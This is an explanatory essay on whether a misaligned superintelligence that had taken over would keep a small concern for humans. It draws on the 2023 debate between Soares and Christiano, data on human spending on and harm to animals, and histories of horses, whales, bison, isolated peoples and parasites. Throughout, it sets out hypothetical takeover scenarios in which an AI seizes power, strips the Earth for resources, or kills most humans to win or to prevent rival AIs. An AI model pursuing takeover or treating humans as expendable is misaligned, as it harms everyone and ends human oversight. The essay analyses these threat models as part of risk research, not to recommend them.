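# Human treatment of animals and weaker beings as evidence on whether advanced AI would keep a small concern for humans

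## What is the argument from human treatment of animals?

The argument from human treatment of animals concerns how an artificial intelligence much more capable than people would treat them once it no longer had to take them into account. Humans hold roughly that position over other animals today. People farm animals, clear their habitats and have driven some species to extinction, but they also spend a little to help them, for example on nature reserves. Some writers on AI safety infer that an advanced AI might keep a similarly slight concern for humans, and that this could be enough for it to leave them alive. Others think that almost nothing about machines follows from the comparison.

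The animal argument is about whether people would survive after a misaligned superintelligence has taken over. A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than humans at nearly every task that matters for achieving its goals. An AI is misaligned if its goals differ from those its makers intended. This can happen without malice if, for example, the makers want honest work but training rewards work that only looks good. Takeover means misaligned AIs gaining effectively all power over the world's future.

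### The wholly indifferent AI

The best-known reason to think advanced AI would not spare humans is indifference rather than hatred. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from AI, said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that if AIs don't care about people at all and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect".

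*But why would the AI kill us?* (Soares, 2023) gives a longer version of the argument and quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's line that "you are made of atoms which it can use for something else". It argues that almost any goal is easier to achieve with more matter and energy. Living things hold a good deal of energy, which is why animals eat plants and one another, and an AI that burned them could think and build a little sooner.

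Soares gives two answers to the objection that the Earth is tiny and an AI could mine asteroids instead. First, the AI could kill people without touching their bodies. If it enclosed the sun to capture all its light, in a hypothetical structure known as a Dyson sphere, the Earth would freeze. Second, an indifferent AI doesn't have to choose between the sun and the biosphere. It would take both, as long as the biosphere yields more energy than harvesting it uses.

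Soares adds a motive for killing people that is unrelated to fuel. People who have just built one superintelligence could build another, which might threaten the first even if people themselves do not. He thinks killing everyone would be easier than policing them forever. A commenter on the post doubted this, arguing that a civilization of superintelligent machines could assign a couple of guards to every living human using only a tiny share of its resources.

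Either way, the reasoning depends on the AI not caring about humans at all. If it had any preference about whether they live, it would have to weigh the fuel and the guards against that preference.

### The animal comparison as warning and as hope

People compared humans under machines with animals under humans long before computers existed. In June 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler, signing himself "Cellarius", sent a letter titled *Darwin Among the Machines* to *The Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand. He predicted that man would become to the machine what the horse and the dog are to man, and he expected this to be fairly comfortable. He thought humans generally treat their livestock kindly because they depend on it, and that machines would depend on humans to feed them, repair them and build their offspring. He was writing before factory farming. Although he expected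 machines to treat humans well, he called in the same letter for the immediate destruction of every machine on Earth.

The historian Yuval Noah Harari gave the best-known modern version of the warning in *Homo Deus* (English edition 2016). In a passage quoted in Goodreads' *Homo Deus Quotes*, he advises anyone curious about how super-intelligent cyborgs might treat ordinary humans to start with how humans treat their less intelligent animal cousins. He admits that the analogy is imperfect but calls it "the best archetype we can actually observe rather than just imagine". A reviewer for *Prospect* (2016) took Harari to mean that a new super-species may end up treating humans the way humans treat domesticated animals. But in this passage Harari only suggests where to look, and humans run animal sanctuaries as well as slaughterhouses.

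Butler's own reason for hope, that machines would need human mechanics, doesn't apply to a superintelligence that can run its own factories. Soares illustrates this with cows and horses. He says one big reason humans haven't taken cows apart for raw materials is that they don't yet know how to turn the materials into anything more useful than a cow, and that laboratory-grown meat may change this. Horses lost their usefulness when cars replaced them, and their numbers collapsed.

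Soares concedes that there are still horses because some people like having them around. An AI would likewise keep humans if it liked having them around more than it liked whatever it could make out of their atoms, but he doesn't believe anyone knows how to build such an AI. The hopeful version of the argument starts from the fact that people still keep some horses.

### The exchange of 2023

Soares ended his post by imagining a reader who expects the AI to care about humans at least a tiny bit. He declined to argue the point at length, but he thinks solving the entire alignment problem is only slightly harder than making an AI care a tiny bit in a way that lasts as it grows more capable and reflects on its own values.

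Paul Christiano, who pioneered the training of AI on human feedback, replied under the post that Soares had skipped the only question that mattered. He guessed that killing humans would gain a superintelligence between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources, so even a tiny preference for or against humans would decide whether it killed them. He thought acting on such a preference would take few resources. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year for the whole species, and people would pay far more than that to protect the environment, treat fictional characters well, or respect gods they are fairly sure don't exist.

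Soares answered that his post covered only an utterly indifferent AI, and he later added a note at the top saying so. The two were therefore partly arguing about different things, and Christiano did not really contest the narrow claim. He thought it possible that an AI would care about nothing human and kill people for resources, but less likely than other ways AI could end up killing people. Soares called it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something *resembling* humans. He expected such an AI to build an improved version of humans and not keep the originals, which he counts as killing them.

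A fuller statement of the argument appeared later that year under another of Soares's posts, "Cosmopolitan values don't come free". Soares argued that wanting all minds to flourish, however alien, is itself a human value, and that its breadth gives a machine no reason to share it. A person may wish an ant queen well, for example, without the ant queen returning the wish. Christiano agreed, but he objected that the post gave the impression that AIs would have no kindness at all, and he defined "kindness" narrowly in order to dispute this.

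Kindness in his sense is caring that whatever weak agents happen to exist get what they want. Wanting actual cows to get what they want qualifies, but merely enjoying how they look does not, since a person with only that taste could swap them for more attractive cow-shaped objects. He measured kindness by the share of its resources that an agent would give to helping weak agents get what they want, or equivalently by how much that preference counts when it conflicts with the agent's other preferences. He was interested only in very small amounts. "Small concern" here means a preference for the welfare or wishes of weaker beings that is strong enough to motivate a trivial effort but not a real sacrifice. He set aside spite and any bargain the AI might strike with other powerful beings.

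Christiano argued from the human mind, the only known example of a highly intelligent one. Humans have a great jumble of preferences, including enough kindness that they devote more than a millionth of their resources to it. They do kill cows, but for something they want, and they wouldn't do it for an arbitrarily small gain. With humans as the only data point, Christiano found it strange to be confident that AIs would have a million times less kindness.

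Soares conceded that if an AI did spend a trillionth of its resources on fulfilling the preferences of existing weak agents, in precisely the right way, there was a decent chance of an enjoyable future for the people now alive. His doubts were about "precisely the right way". He called the property "pseudokindness", because "kindness" has too many other associations, and questioned whether even humans have it. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum that hosted the discussion, doubted that pseudokindness would survive long reflection in humans or in AIs.

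### The argument in steps

Put together, Christiano's replies come to this:

1. Humans care slightly about beings much weaker than themselves.
2. Nobody wrote that concern into them.
3. Minds formed by other messy processes, AI training included, may acquire a similar concern.
4. Leaving humans alive would cost a superintelligence very little.
5. So a slight concern might be enough for it to leave them alive.

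The words "may" and "might" are appropriate here. Christiano was arguing against the claim that everyone will almost certainly die, so he needed to show only a serious chance of survival.

Step 1 can be checked against the record of how much humans spend on animals compared with how much they harm them, and of whether the weak beings that survived did so because somebody cared or because they were useful, remote or too much trouble to remove. The harm alone doesn't refute step 1, because a small concern is outweighed whenever something large is on the other side, which is roughly what happens with chickens. But this means step 1 is worth little without step 4, which requires humans to be, for the AI, less like chickens and more like a meadow that nobody particularly wants to build on. That depends on how much the AI would have to give up to spare humans, and how much it would be willing to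 give up out of concern for them.

Step 2 requires an explanation of where human concern for animals came from. If it grew out of something machines lack, such as kinship or a long childhood, step 3 is harder to defend. Of the five steps, step 3 is the one the argument depends on most, and it has the least support. Assessing it requires knowing how far one species can serve as a guide to minds in general, whether training would leave AIs with a similar concern, and whether current models show any sign of it.

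Step 5 can fail even if the other four hold. An AI might care about humans but want something for them that they would hate. Or its concern might weaken as it gains power, reconsiders its values, or competes with other AIs that never had any.

### Written-in and learned weights

The argument from human treatment of animals applies to AIs whose small concern for humans was not written in as an explicit weight. If a designer gave an AI a formula for scoring outcomes, with 999,999 parts for making paperclips and one part for human welfare, nobody would need to study animals to predict what the AI would do, since the answer would be in the formula.

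Developers start today's AI systems as networks of billions of adjustable numbers. An automatic procedure adjusts the numbers until the network predicts human writing well, then adjusts them further until its answers earn good ratings. Any preferences that result are encoded in the numbers, and nobody chose those preferences one by one. Such preferences are learned weights, which arise from evolution, upbringing or training. Yudkowsky and Soares describe such systems as "grown rather than crafted" in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They think any attempt to list every human desire and fix a weight for each is doomed. They can imagine engineers one day making an AI pursue whatever humans are trying to do, but not with present methods.

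Human concern for animals also came from an optimization process. Natural selection favoured genes that left more descendants, and people care about a stranger's donkey even though this has at best a loose connection with leaving descendants. The human case bears on AIs that get their preferences from training because it is an example of a process that optimized for one thing and left behind a concern for another. Christiano also used it to answer the objection that nobody knows how to align an AI. Nobody was trying to make humans kind either, so not knowing how to produce kindness on purpose is poor evidence that it won't arise by accident.

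A concern for humans that an AI learns by accident could be aimed at slightly the wrong thing, as well as being too weak. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that getting some humanlike values into a machine is different from getting all of them in at low weight. Their example is an AI with a drive a bit like conservationism that keeps a version of humanity it has edited to suit its own taste. In a companion page, *Won't AI want to keep us happy and healthy*, they call the step from human conservation to AI conservation "wishful thinking", because the human drive is a fluke and mixed up with everything else people like. People campaign for pandas, for example, while the gastric-brooding frog died out in obscurity. This seems right as far as it goes, so anyone who relies on a learned concern has to argue that it would be both strong enough and aimed at the right thing.

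Ilya Sutskever, who heads the company Safe Superintelligence, told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that developers should deliberately build an AI that cares about sentient life in general. He thinks this may be easier than building one that cares about humans alone, since the AI would be sentient itself. He offered human empathy for animals as a precedent, saying that perhaps it's "not big enough, but it exists". Patel objected that most sentient beings would eventually be AIs, trillions of them, so humans would be a very small share of what such an AI cared about.

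### What the argument does not claim

None of the argument's five steps implies that humans would stay in charge. Deer in a well-run reserve have no say in how the wardens run it, and people who survived because a superintelligence had a small concern for them would be in much the same position.

No one in the 2023 exchange offers the argument as a reason to accept takeover. Early that year, in *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano (2023) told a workshop that the danger deserved serious work. In his replies to Soares, he called takeover an irreversible decision that would probably be a mistake even if it didn't kill billions. He also listed ways people could die that a small concern for them might not prevent. AIs at war with one another might strip the Earth for a few days' advantage. A fairly weak AI might kill a great many people to take over. An AI might also have some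 other preference that conflicts with anyone living on Earth, such as wanting to turn this particular planet into a data center.

Yudkowsky and Soares think it would be a tragedy for humans to end up in a terrarium, even happily, given what humanity could have done with the stars. The two sides agree that an AI takeover would be a disaster but disagree about whether it would kill everyone. Christiano thought this disagreement was worth arguing about because overconfident predictions of death make the people who warn about AI look unreasonable. Another commenter said it matters because most people care much more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls the galaxies. Soares doubted that most people would still say so if they thought about it for longer.

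## How much do humans spend on animals, and how much harm do they do them?

Christiano claims that humans give well over a millionth of their resources to protecting what weak agents want. World output is near $100 trillion a year, so a millionth of it is about $100 million and a trillionth is about $100. Conservation budgets are hundreds of times larger than $100 million, while spending on behalf of individual animals exceeds that figure by much less. People also kill tens of billions of land animals a year for food, and some readers of the 2023 exchange thought this made the small sums spent on protecting animals irrelevant.

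### Spending on nature

According to UNEP's *State of Finance for Nature 2026* (2026), a survey by the United Nations' environment programme, governments and private investors put $220 billion into "nature-based solutions" in 2023. The term covers work that protects, restores or sustainably manages ecosystems. The sum is 0.22% of $100 trillion, or 2,200 millionths. (UNEP also equates $571 billion with 0.5% of world output, which implies a total nearer $114 trillion. On that basis all the shares below would be about an eighth lower.)

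Much of this money is meant to benefit people. UNEP's definition requires a nature-based solution to benefit humans as well as wildlife. The total includes $66.3 billion of public spending on sustainable farming, forestry and fishing, and about $30 billion on wastewater and pollution. The largest private item is $7.1 billion of biodiversity offsets, which developers buy because the law requires them to compensate for habitat they destroy.

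Without all that, and without environmental administration, foreign aid and the rest of the private money, $82.2 billion remains, or about 820 millionths of world output. Governments spent this at home on biodiversity and landscapes. The figure is a rough estimate, because UNEP assumes that the same fixed share of certain government budget lines goes to nature in every country. It also includes spending on things people want for themselves, such as tourism from national parks and clean reservoirs from forested valleys.

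Budgets don't record why money is spent, so we can't cleanly subtract these benefits. But even if only one dollar in 800 were spent for the sake of wild creatures, the share would still reach a millionth. If a tenth of the money were, it would be about 80 millionths.

Charitable giving is better evidence of motive, since donors mostly get nothing back, but the amounts are small. UNEP counts $271 million of private philanthropy for nature in 2023, down from $692 million in 2021. Only a little over half of the 2023 money went to biodiversity and the protection of ecosystems, and that share is between one and two millionths of world output. UNEP leaves out the budgets of environmental charities, partly to avoid double counting, so the true figure is probably higher.

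### Species and individual animals

Kindness in Christiano's sense means that weak agents get what they want, and a species doesn't want anything. Conservationists sometimes save one species by killing animals of another, which are weak agents too. Simkins, Sutherland and colleagues (2025), in *Past conservation efforts reveal which actions lead to positive outcomes for species*, mention the Campbell teal, a duck that recovered after people eradicated the rats on Campbell Island. But conservation also serves many individual animals, since a bird whose forest is still standing presumably gets more of what it wants than one whose forest is gone.

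Groups that campaign for farmed animals come closer to what Christiano meant. Stray Dog Institute's *State of the Movement 2024* surveyed 211 of them in 50 countries and found they spend $259.6 million a year, about 2.6 millionths of world output. Of that, 3%, roughly $8 million, pays for direct care such as sanctuaries, rescue and veterinary treatment. Most of the rest goes to building the movement and persuading companies, governments and the public.

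This total is a minimum because it leaves out pet shelters and wildlife rescue. It also leaves out what farmers and shoppers pay for better conditions when a campaign succeeds, since charities' accounts don't include that money. Owners spend far more on their pets, but they get company in return, so that spending is poor evidence of concern for weaker beings for their own sake.

| Spending | Dollars a year | Millionths of world output |
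|---|---|---|
| All nature-based solutions (UNEP) | 220 billion | 2,200 |
| Domestic public spending on biodiversity and landscapes (UNEP) | 82.2 billion | 820 |
| Private philanthropy for nature (UNEP) | 271 million | 2.7 |
| Campaign groups for farmed animals (Stray Dog Institute) | 259.6 million | 2.6 |
| Direct care by those groups (Stray Dog Institute) | about 8 million | 0.08 |

On these numbers, Christiano's claim holds comfortably for wild nature but only just for the wishes of individual animals. He allowed for this, since he expected cows to get only a small part of the total. A threshold of a trillionth is easily met, since the farmed-animal groups alone spend about 2.6 million times that much.

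### What conservation has achieved

Protected areas cover 17.6% of the world's land and inland waters and 8.4% of its seas, according to figures cited by Simkins and colleagues. These shares are far larger than a few hundred millionths, but they overstate how much humans give up, because protected areas tend to be in remote places with less human pressure, and some are protected in law but not in practice. About 91% of threatened species have too little of their habitat inside protected areas.

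Extinctions are a better test of whether the effort changes anything. Bolam, Mair and colleagues (2020), in *How many bird and mammal extinctions has recent conservation action prevented?*, estimated how many species would have died out in the wild between 1993 and 2020 if all conservation had stopped in 1993. They searched the Red List, the standard international register of extinction risk, for species that had fallen below 250 mature individuals, still faced threats and had received help. Specialists reviewed the results, which left 39 birds and 21 mammals. Panels of 28 bird experts and 26 mammal experts then individually and anonymously estimated the probability that each species would have gone extinct without help. The experts discussed the results by phone and could revise their estimates.

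By this estimate, conservation prevented 21 to 32 bird extinctions and 7 to 16 mammal extinctions. The low figures count species for which the panel's median estimate was at least 90%, and the high figures count those above 50%. Both include a few species that survived only in captivity. Ten bird and five mammal species died out in those years, or very probably did, so without conservation there would have been 2.9 to 4.2 times as many extinctions.

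Nobody can observe what would have happened if conservation had stopped, and the experts, who all helped write the paper, might be inclined to think well of conservation work. But the method also biases the estimate downward by giving conservation no credit for species outside the short list. *Biocultural aspects of species extinctions* calls the estimate "almost certainly an underestimate" for a similar reason, citing species that earlier help kept from becoming so rare.

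Smith, Ewen and colleagues (2026), in *Inevitable fates?*, examined recorded outcomes for 141 bird and mammal species that had dropped below 50 wild individuals at some point since 1950, long enough ago for the result to be known. People directly helped 51 of these species, for example by controlling predators, providing nest boxes or breeding animals in captivity. Of the 51, six (12%) went extinct and 31 recovered to at least 100 individuals. Of the 90 that got no direct help, 33 (37%) went extinct and two recovered.

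Conservationists may have picked the species with better prospects, so the gap between 12% and 37% could overstate the effect of their help. But selection alone is unlikely to explain 31 recoveries against two. The concern is also patchy, since in the same data nearly two-thirds of the species closest to extinction got no direct help.

Meanwhile, extinction risk is generally rising. Simkins and colleagues found that 1,220 species of amphibians, birds and mammals had moved into a worse Red List category since 1980 and only 201 into a better one. Twenty-five moved from the safest category to "critically endangered", and none moved the other way. *Measuring trends in extinction risk*, a review of an index based on the Red List, reports that the status of land vertebrates would have worsened at least a fifth faster without conservation.

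*A global indicator of species recovery*, which scores species by how close they are to full recovery, reports a larger effect. The score for its sample fell from 64% in 1950 to 45% in 2020, and would have fallen to an estimated 30% without conservation. If that estimate is right, conservation prevented a little under half of the loss that would otherwise have occurred, though the sample was illustrative and may not represent species in general.

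### Farming, fishing and displacement

People slaughtered 87.9 billion land animals for food in 2024, roughly eleven for every person alive, according to Faunalytics' *Global Animal Slaughter Statistics & Charts* (2026), which draws on data from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO). The number rose by 1.85% in a year, about twice as fast as the human population. Most of the animals were chickens, and the 4.2 billion ducks outnumbered the pigs, sheep and cows combined. Farming animals produced 374 million tonnes of meat, 985 million tonnes of milk and 100 million tonnes of eggs, according to FAO's *Agricultural production statistics 2010–2024* (2025).

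Figures for fish are much rougher, because the FAO records them by weight. *Beneath the Surface*, from Farmed Animal Funders, a group of donors to animal campaigns, estimates that people kill more than 100 billion farmed fish and 440 billion farmed shrimp each year, most of them without any legal or other protection. These figures exclude wild-caught fish. Even if the true numbers were half as large, aquatic animals would still be most of the animals that people farm and kill.

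The share of farmed animals in intensive systems is also uncertain. BusinessDay, a Nigerian newspaper, reports that 23 billion animals are in factory farms at any moment, but this figure is a rough guide at best. Dividing it by the 87.9 billion slaughtered would not give the share, because a meat chicken lives for only a few weeks, so one place in a shed holds several birds over a year.

Wild animals have mostly declined. *The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (2025) estimates that wild mammals weighed about 200 million tonnes in total in the 1850s, roughly as much as humans and their domestic mammals together. The wild total has since fallen by more than half, while the combined weight of humans and domestic mammals has grown to about 1,100 million tonnes. The nineteenth-century estimates rest on limited data, but the direction of change is hardly in doubt.

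The contrast is starker on land. The Weizmann Institute in Israel estimates that livestock weigh 630 million tonnes, about thirty times as much as wild land mammals, which weigh 20 million. Domestic dogs weigh as much as all wild land mammals combined. Daily Maverick (2025) reports that wild land mammals weighed about 50 million tonnes in 1850, when African elephants alone weighed roughly as much as all wild land mammals do now. The decline began long before 1850. Our World in Data estimates that wild mammal biomass has fallen by roughly 85% over the past 100,000 years.

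### Does the harm cancel the help?

One reader of the exchange between Christiano and Soares accepted that humans spend more than a millionth of their resources on animals, but objected that humans spend vastly more on using animals against their interests. On this view, an AI's small kindness toward humans would be reassuring only if the AI's other goals did not outweigh it.

UNEP makes a similar comparison, counting $7.3 trillion of finance that harmed nature in 2023, more than thirty times the $220 billion that helped. But the two sums measure different things. About $4.9 trillion of the harmful finance consists of bonds, loans and shares in industries such as energy and utilities, and the other $2.4 trillion is public subsidy, mainly for fossil fuels, farming and water. People don't lend to power companies in order to harm animals. The ratio shows how much economic activity damages nature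 as a side effect, not how much people would pay to damage it.

Farmed animals are stronger evidence for the objection, because killing them is the purpose of the business. The campaign groups' total budget is about 0.3 cents per land animal slaughtered.

Comparing totals is misleading, though, because an agent with a small concern weighs its gain against the harm one case at a time. Christiano had already made this point about cows in the comment that the reader was answering. Suppose a man would pay ten cents to keep a chicken alive. He eats chicken for dinner, because dinner is worth several dollars to him, and he also steers around a chicken in the road, because he loses nothing by doing so. In total, he would do chickens far more harm than good, but he would still spare one whenever that cost him less than ten cents.

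Bolam's birds were rescued and Smith's species recovered because people cared about them. The objection still holds for any being that someone more powerful has a serious use for.

Wild mammals are perhaps a more worrying precedent than chickens. Farmers want the chickens themselves, but many wild animals, including some that always had admirers, disappeared because people wanted the land they lived on. That is closer to the case of an AI that wants the Earth's matter and energy and has no particular use for humans.

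Animals can receive human concern and still fare badly. Of the money that Stray Dog Institute could trace to particular kinds of farmed animal, 26% went to chickens, 5% to pigs and 2% to cattle, yet people still kill tens of billions of chickens every year.

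## What decided whether weaker beings were spared, and do those conditions hold between AI and humans?

Whether people left a weaker being alive rarely depended on concern alone. It also depended on whether they had a use for it, whether it occupied something they wanted, whether it could hurt them, and how much they would lose by leaving it alone. Five histories show how these conditions combined. One is about people and is included because the two sides had very unequal power, not because either was less human.

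### Horses after the motor vehicle

American farms had almost 26 million horses and mules in 1920 and fewer than 3.4 million in 1958, according to Csorba's *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (1959), written for the US Department of Agriculture. Over nearly the same period, the number of tractors rose from about 246,000 to nearly 4.7 million (Southeast AgNet, 2026). Csorba cites a study of Southern farms in 1943 which found that for some jobs a tractor cut operating costs per acre by up to half compared with a mule. Farmers had a financial reason to replace their animals, even though they had not turned against them.

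Many of the animals became pet food. The number that federally inspected plants slaughtered for animal food equalled 6% of the decline in the number on farms in 1940, and about 40% from 1948 to 1958. Much of the remaining decline presumably came from farmers breeding too few foals to replace the animals they lost.

The number of horses has since recovered somewhat. The American Horse Council's *Economic impact study* puts the US total at 6.65 million in 2023, including horses kept off farms. The American Horse Council Foundation's *2023 Economic Impact Study of the Maryland Horse Industry* (2024) reports that about 3,100 of Maryland's roughly 94,000 horses did traditional work. Rescues, sanctuaries, therapy centres, academic programmes and Amish households together held about 1,500. Owners kept most of the rest for recreation, racing and competition.

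This fits Soares's point in *But why would the AI kill us?* that the remaining horses are there because people like them. If an AI had no such liking for humans, he expects it would take humans apart once it could rearrange their atoms into a better trading partner, or into a drone that needs no payment. Tractors replaced farm horses in much the way such a drone would replace humans.

The surviving horses are also weaker evidence of kindness than they seem. Christiano's definition of kindness excludes merely enjoying a creature, and people keep most of Maryland's horses for enjoyment. Fewer than 2% of the state's horses could have been in sanctuaries.

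### Whales before and after the moratorium

Whalers killed nearly three million whales in the twentieth century. Governments set up the International Whaling Commission in 1946 to limit the hunt, but catches kept rising until the early 1960s. Catches then fell because the most valuable species had become scarce and expensive to find. The commission did not agree to ban commercial whaling until 1982, and the ban took effect in 1986. By then whalers had reduced the Antarctic blue whale to around 1% of its former numbers.

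How much credit the ban deserves is disputed. Messinger and Trembath argue in *How Fossil Fuels Saved the Whales, Twice* that regulation became possible only once industry no longer needed whale products. Kerosene and coal gas had displaced whale oil from lamps in the nineteenth century. Industry then found new uses for sperm whale oil, especially in lubricants, and the sperm whale catch peaked at three times its previous high. At an industry meeting in 1971, speakers reported substitutes that matched sperm oil on price and performance, although one warned that few had all its qualities. The United States passed its Marine Mammal Protection Act the following year.

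Messinger and Trembath were answering the journalist Ed Conway, who credits the bans. Richard York of the University of Oregon, quoted in The New Republic, says fossil fuels were also instrumental in developing modern whaling. Messinger and Trembath simplify the order of events, too. The United States listed the sperm whale as endangered in 1970, which barred new imports of its oil, so lubricant makers already had a legal reason to want a substitute in 1971.

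The whaling ban came after most of the profit had gone, but it still matters because whales become worth hunting again as their numbers recover. Several humpback populations have grown enormously since the hunting stopped, and demand remains, since Japan, Norway and Iceland have all continued to kill some whales. Concern for whales seems to have done little to stop the slaughter at its height, but it has helped to stop people from restarting it.

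### The American bison

At least 30 million bison probably lived in North America in 1800. In the early 1870s tanners learned to make bison hides into tough industrial leather, and new railways carried the hides east. In 1889 the zoologist William Hornaday could account for only 1,091 living bison, including those in captivity.

Killing bison provided useful products and freed grassland that ranchers wanted for cattle. Some army officers also welcomed the slaughter because bison fed the Plains peoples who were resisting settlement. Bison had defenders even then, and Congress passed a bill to protect them in 1874, but President Grant never signed it, so it did not become law.

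The bison's defenders had more success once there were few bison left to hunt. Congress protected the Yellowstone herd in 1894. Hornaday and others founded the American Bison Society in 1905, and two years later it helped send 15 animals from the Bronx Zoo to a reserve in Oklahoma. North America now has roughly 400,000 bison. Most are raised for meat on ranches, and a small minority live in herds kept for conservation.

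### North Sentinel Island and its neighbours

The Sentinelese, who probably number between 50 and 200, are hunter-gatherers living on an island of about 60 square kilometres in the Bay of Bengal. In 1880 a British officer carried off two adults and four children. The adults soon fell ill and died, and he returned the children with presents. Indian anthropologists brought coconuts and other gifts from 1967 until the 1990s, when the government ended the visits. The islanders killed two fishermen in 2006 and an American missionary in 2018. India didn't retaliate, and it still forbids outsiders to come within about five kilometres of the island.

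India could easily take North Sentinel Island, but it has no pressing use for the island, and the Sentinelese threaten only people who land there. The Sentinelese also have advocates, in the Indian government and abroad, who argue that contact would expose them to diseases they can't resist.

The Great Andamanese lived on larger islands nearby. The British wanted those islands for a harbour, timber and a penal colony, which they opened in 1858. There were perhaps 5,000 Great Andamanese then. India's 1961 census counted 19, and there are about 50 today. Introduced diseases such as measles and syphilis caused most of the deaths, though the British had not planned the epidemics.

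Indian law protects the Shompen, another isolated people of a few hundred, much as it protects the Sentinelese. But the Shompen live on Great Nicobar, beside one of the world's busiest shipping lanes, and in 2022 India approved a port, an airport and a new town there, partly on land it had reserved for them.

### Parasites that people set out to destroy

Guinea worm is a parasite that people catch from contaminated water, and a year later a worm about a metre long comes out through a blister in the skin. The Carter Center's *Guinea Worm Disease Reaches All-Time Low* (2026) reports that human cases fell from an estimated 3.5 million a year in 1986 to a provisional count of ten in 2025. Countries also reported 683 infected animals, mostly in Cameroon and Chad. The campaign's director calls zero "the only acceptable number", and national programmes investigated more than a million reports in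 2025 to find the remaining infections.

The New World screwworm is a fly whose larvae eat the flesh of living animals. The United States eradicated it by 1966 (Gibbs, 2026, *Flesh-eating screwworm cases surge across U.S. southwest*). Planners released huge numbers of sterile males, and the wild females that mated with them had no offspring. The United States and its partners later pushed the fly south through Mexico and Central America.

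Containment eventually failed. Panama and Costa Rica reported a new outbreak in 2023, and it reached the United States in June 2026. The United States had 128 confirmed cases by 12 November (Kite, 2026, *USDA reports sharp spike in New World screwworm infestations*). At the end of the month the fly was still spreading and officials were short of sterile flies (Davies, 2026, *New World screwworm spreads across Southwest*). Both American parties want more sterile flies (Birenbaum, 2026, *USDA races to breed sterile flies to combat screwworm in Texas*).

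*Deliberate extinction by genome modification* (2025), published in *Science*, weighs the screwworm fly's possible intrinsic value against the suffering it causes. The paper holds that economic interest alone could not justify an extinction, but most of its contributors supported this one, as The Hastings Center's *The Existential Possibilities for Genome Modification of Species* explains. They did so partly for the welfare of the animals that the larvae eat. Concern for some weaker beings can therefore be a reason to exterminate others, and if an AI came to care about chickens, it could have a similar reason to act against humans, who harm them.

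### What the cases have in common

| Weaker party | Useful? | In the way? | A threat? | Cheap to spare? | Champions? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US farm horses, 1920–58 | Less each year | Somewhat | No | No, they need feed | Some riders and breeders | Down about 87% |
| Whales, to the early 1960s | Very | No | No | No | Few | Some species nearly gone |
| Whales, since 1986 | Slightly | No | No | Yes | Many | Several populations recovering |
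| Bison, 1870s and 1880s | Yes, for hides | Yes | Indirectly | No | Some, overruled | 1,091 left |
| Bison, since 1905 | Yes, for meat | Rarely | No | Mostly | Yes | About 400,000 |
| Sentinelese | No | No | Only to visitors | Yes | Yes | Left alone |
| Great Andamanese, from 1858 | Slightly | Yes | Slightly | No | Few | From perhaps 5,000 to about 50 |
| Guinea worm | No | No | Yes | No | None to speak of | Ten human cases in 2025 |
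| Screwworm | No | No | Yes | No | A few ethicists | Gone from the US by 1966, back in 2026 |

Defenders of weaker beings succeeded when the stronger side had little to lose, and failed or stayed silent when it had a lot to lose. Nobody in these histories gave up anything very valuable out of concern alone. We would expect this pattern if the strong cared only a little about the weak. But famous cases aren't a fair sample of history, and people have sometimes made large sacrifices for others, as Britain did in suppressing the slave trade.

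One argument in the online debate about AI is that this pattern should reassure us. Its proponents claim that since people began to care about preservation, extinctions have mostly affected species that are inconvenient to preserve, and that factory farming is a side effect of getting something valuable out of animals. They argue that a superintelligence would have no use for humans and would lose little by sparing them, so if it kept some humanlike sensibilities, it would have no reason to farm people or wipe them out.

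The argument about farming is persuasive but incomplete. People confine chickens because they want meat and eggs, and it is hard to think what an AI would gain from confining humans. But if humans are useless to an AI, it has one less reason to keep them alive as well as one less reason to mistreat them. The number of horses on American farms peaked when people worked them hard, and collapsed when the work ended.

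The part about extinction fits whales and bison, but humans have not always saved a species when doing so was cheap. The Stephens Island wren, a nearly flightless bird in New Zealand, died out within a few years of a lighthouse opening on its island in 1894, because cats had arrived with the keepers. Keeping the cats away would have cost almost nothing. As the figures on rescued species showed, most of the birds and mammals closest to extinction got no direct help either. An AI would at least know that humans existed, so it would be less likely to destroy them through ignorance.

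The argument was a reply to another participant's claim that humans spared only the species they didn't compete with or couldn't wipe out. That describes most of history but is too strong for the present. Whaling fleets could kill the remaining blue whales, and the Indian navy could clear North Sentinel, but they don't. The two views differ mainly on whether the Earth would be more like North Sentinel or Great Nicobar to an AI, which depends on how much the AI would have to give up to spare it.

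### Humans as possible rivals

Unlike cows, which can't build anything that endangers a farmer, humans might build a rival superintelligence. Soares therefore doubts that an AI would leave such "clever antagonists" behind it.

This difference weakens the case that AI would spare humans. The parasite campaigns show that a powerful party may aim for complete eradication when a few survivors could rebuild the population, and the screwworm's return makes that aim look sensible.

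Christiano thinks humanity would pose a negligible threat to a very powerful AI. He estimates that even a moderately advanced civilization could keep the chance of serious trouble from humans below one in a billion by using much less than a trillionth of its resources. This seems plausible, because humans are much easier to contain than flies. A fly needs only a wound to lay its eggs in, but people need chip factories and a great deal of electricity to build a superintelligence, and an AI could take those away without killing anyone.

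The danger is greater during a takeover, when a fairly weak AI couldn't yet spare the resources for reliable guards. Christiano accepts that killing most humans might then be the easiest way for it to win. Its concern for humans could be too small to stop it from killing them, even if the same concern would easily be enough to make it use guards instead a year later.

### Stating wishes and striking bargains

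Unlike whales, humans can object to their treatment and propose alternatives. This should help with an AI that already cares about them a little, because it wouldn't have to guess what they want. The Sentinelese have shown that they want to be left alone by shooting arrows at outsiders, and India has mostly respected their wishes.

But a weaker group's ability to say what it wants doesn't make a stronger group willing to grant it. The Cherokee had a written constitution and won a case in the US Supreme Court in 1832. The United States still drove them from their land in 1838, and perhaps 4,000 of about 16,000 people died. Settlers wanted the land, part of which had gold.

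Bargaining requires something to offer or withhold. People sometimes cite comparative advantage here, the economic principle that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. The principle assumes that both parties and their resources will continue to exist. It doesn't guarantee that trading with the weaker party will be worth more than taking its land, or that the weaker party's work will earn enough to live on. In 1950, for example, horses could still pull ploughs, but their work was often worth less than the hay they ate.

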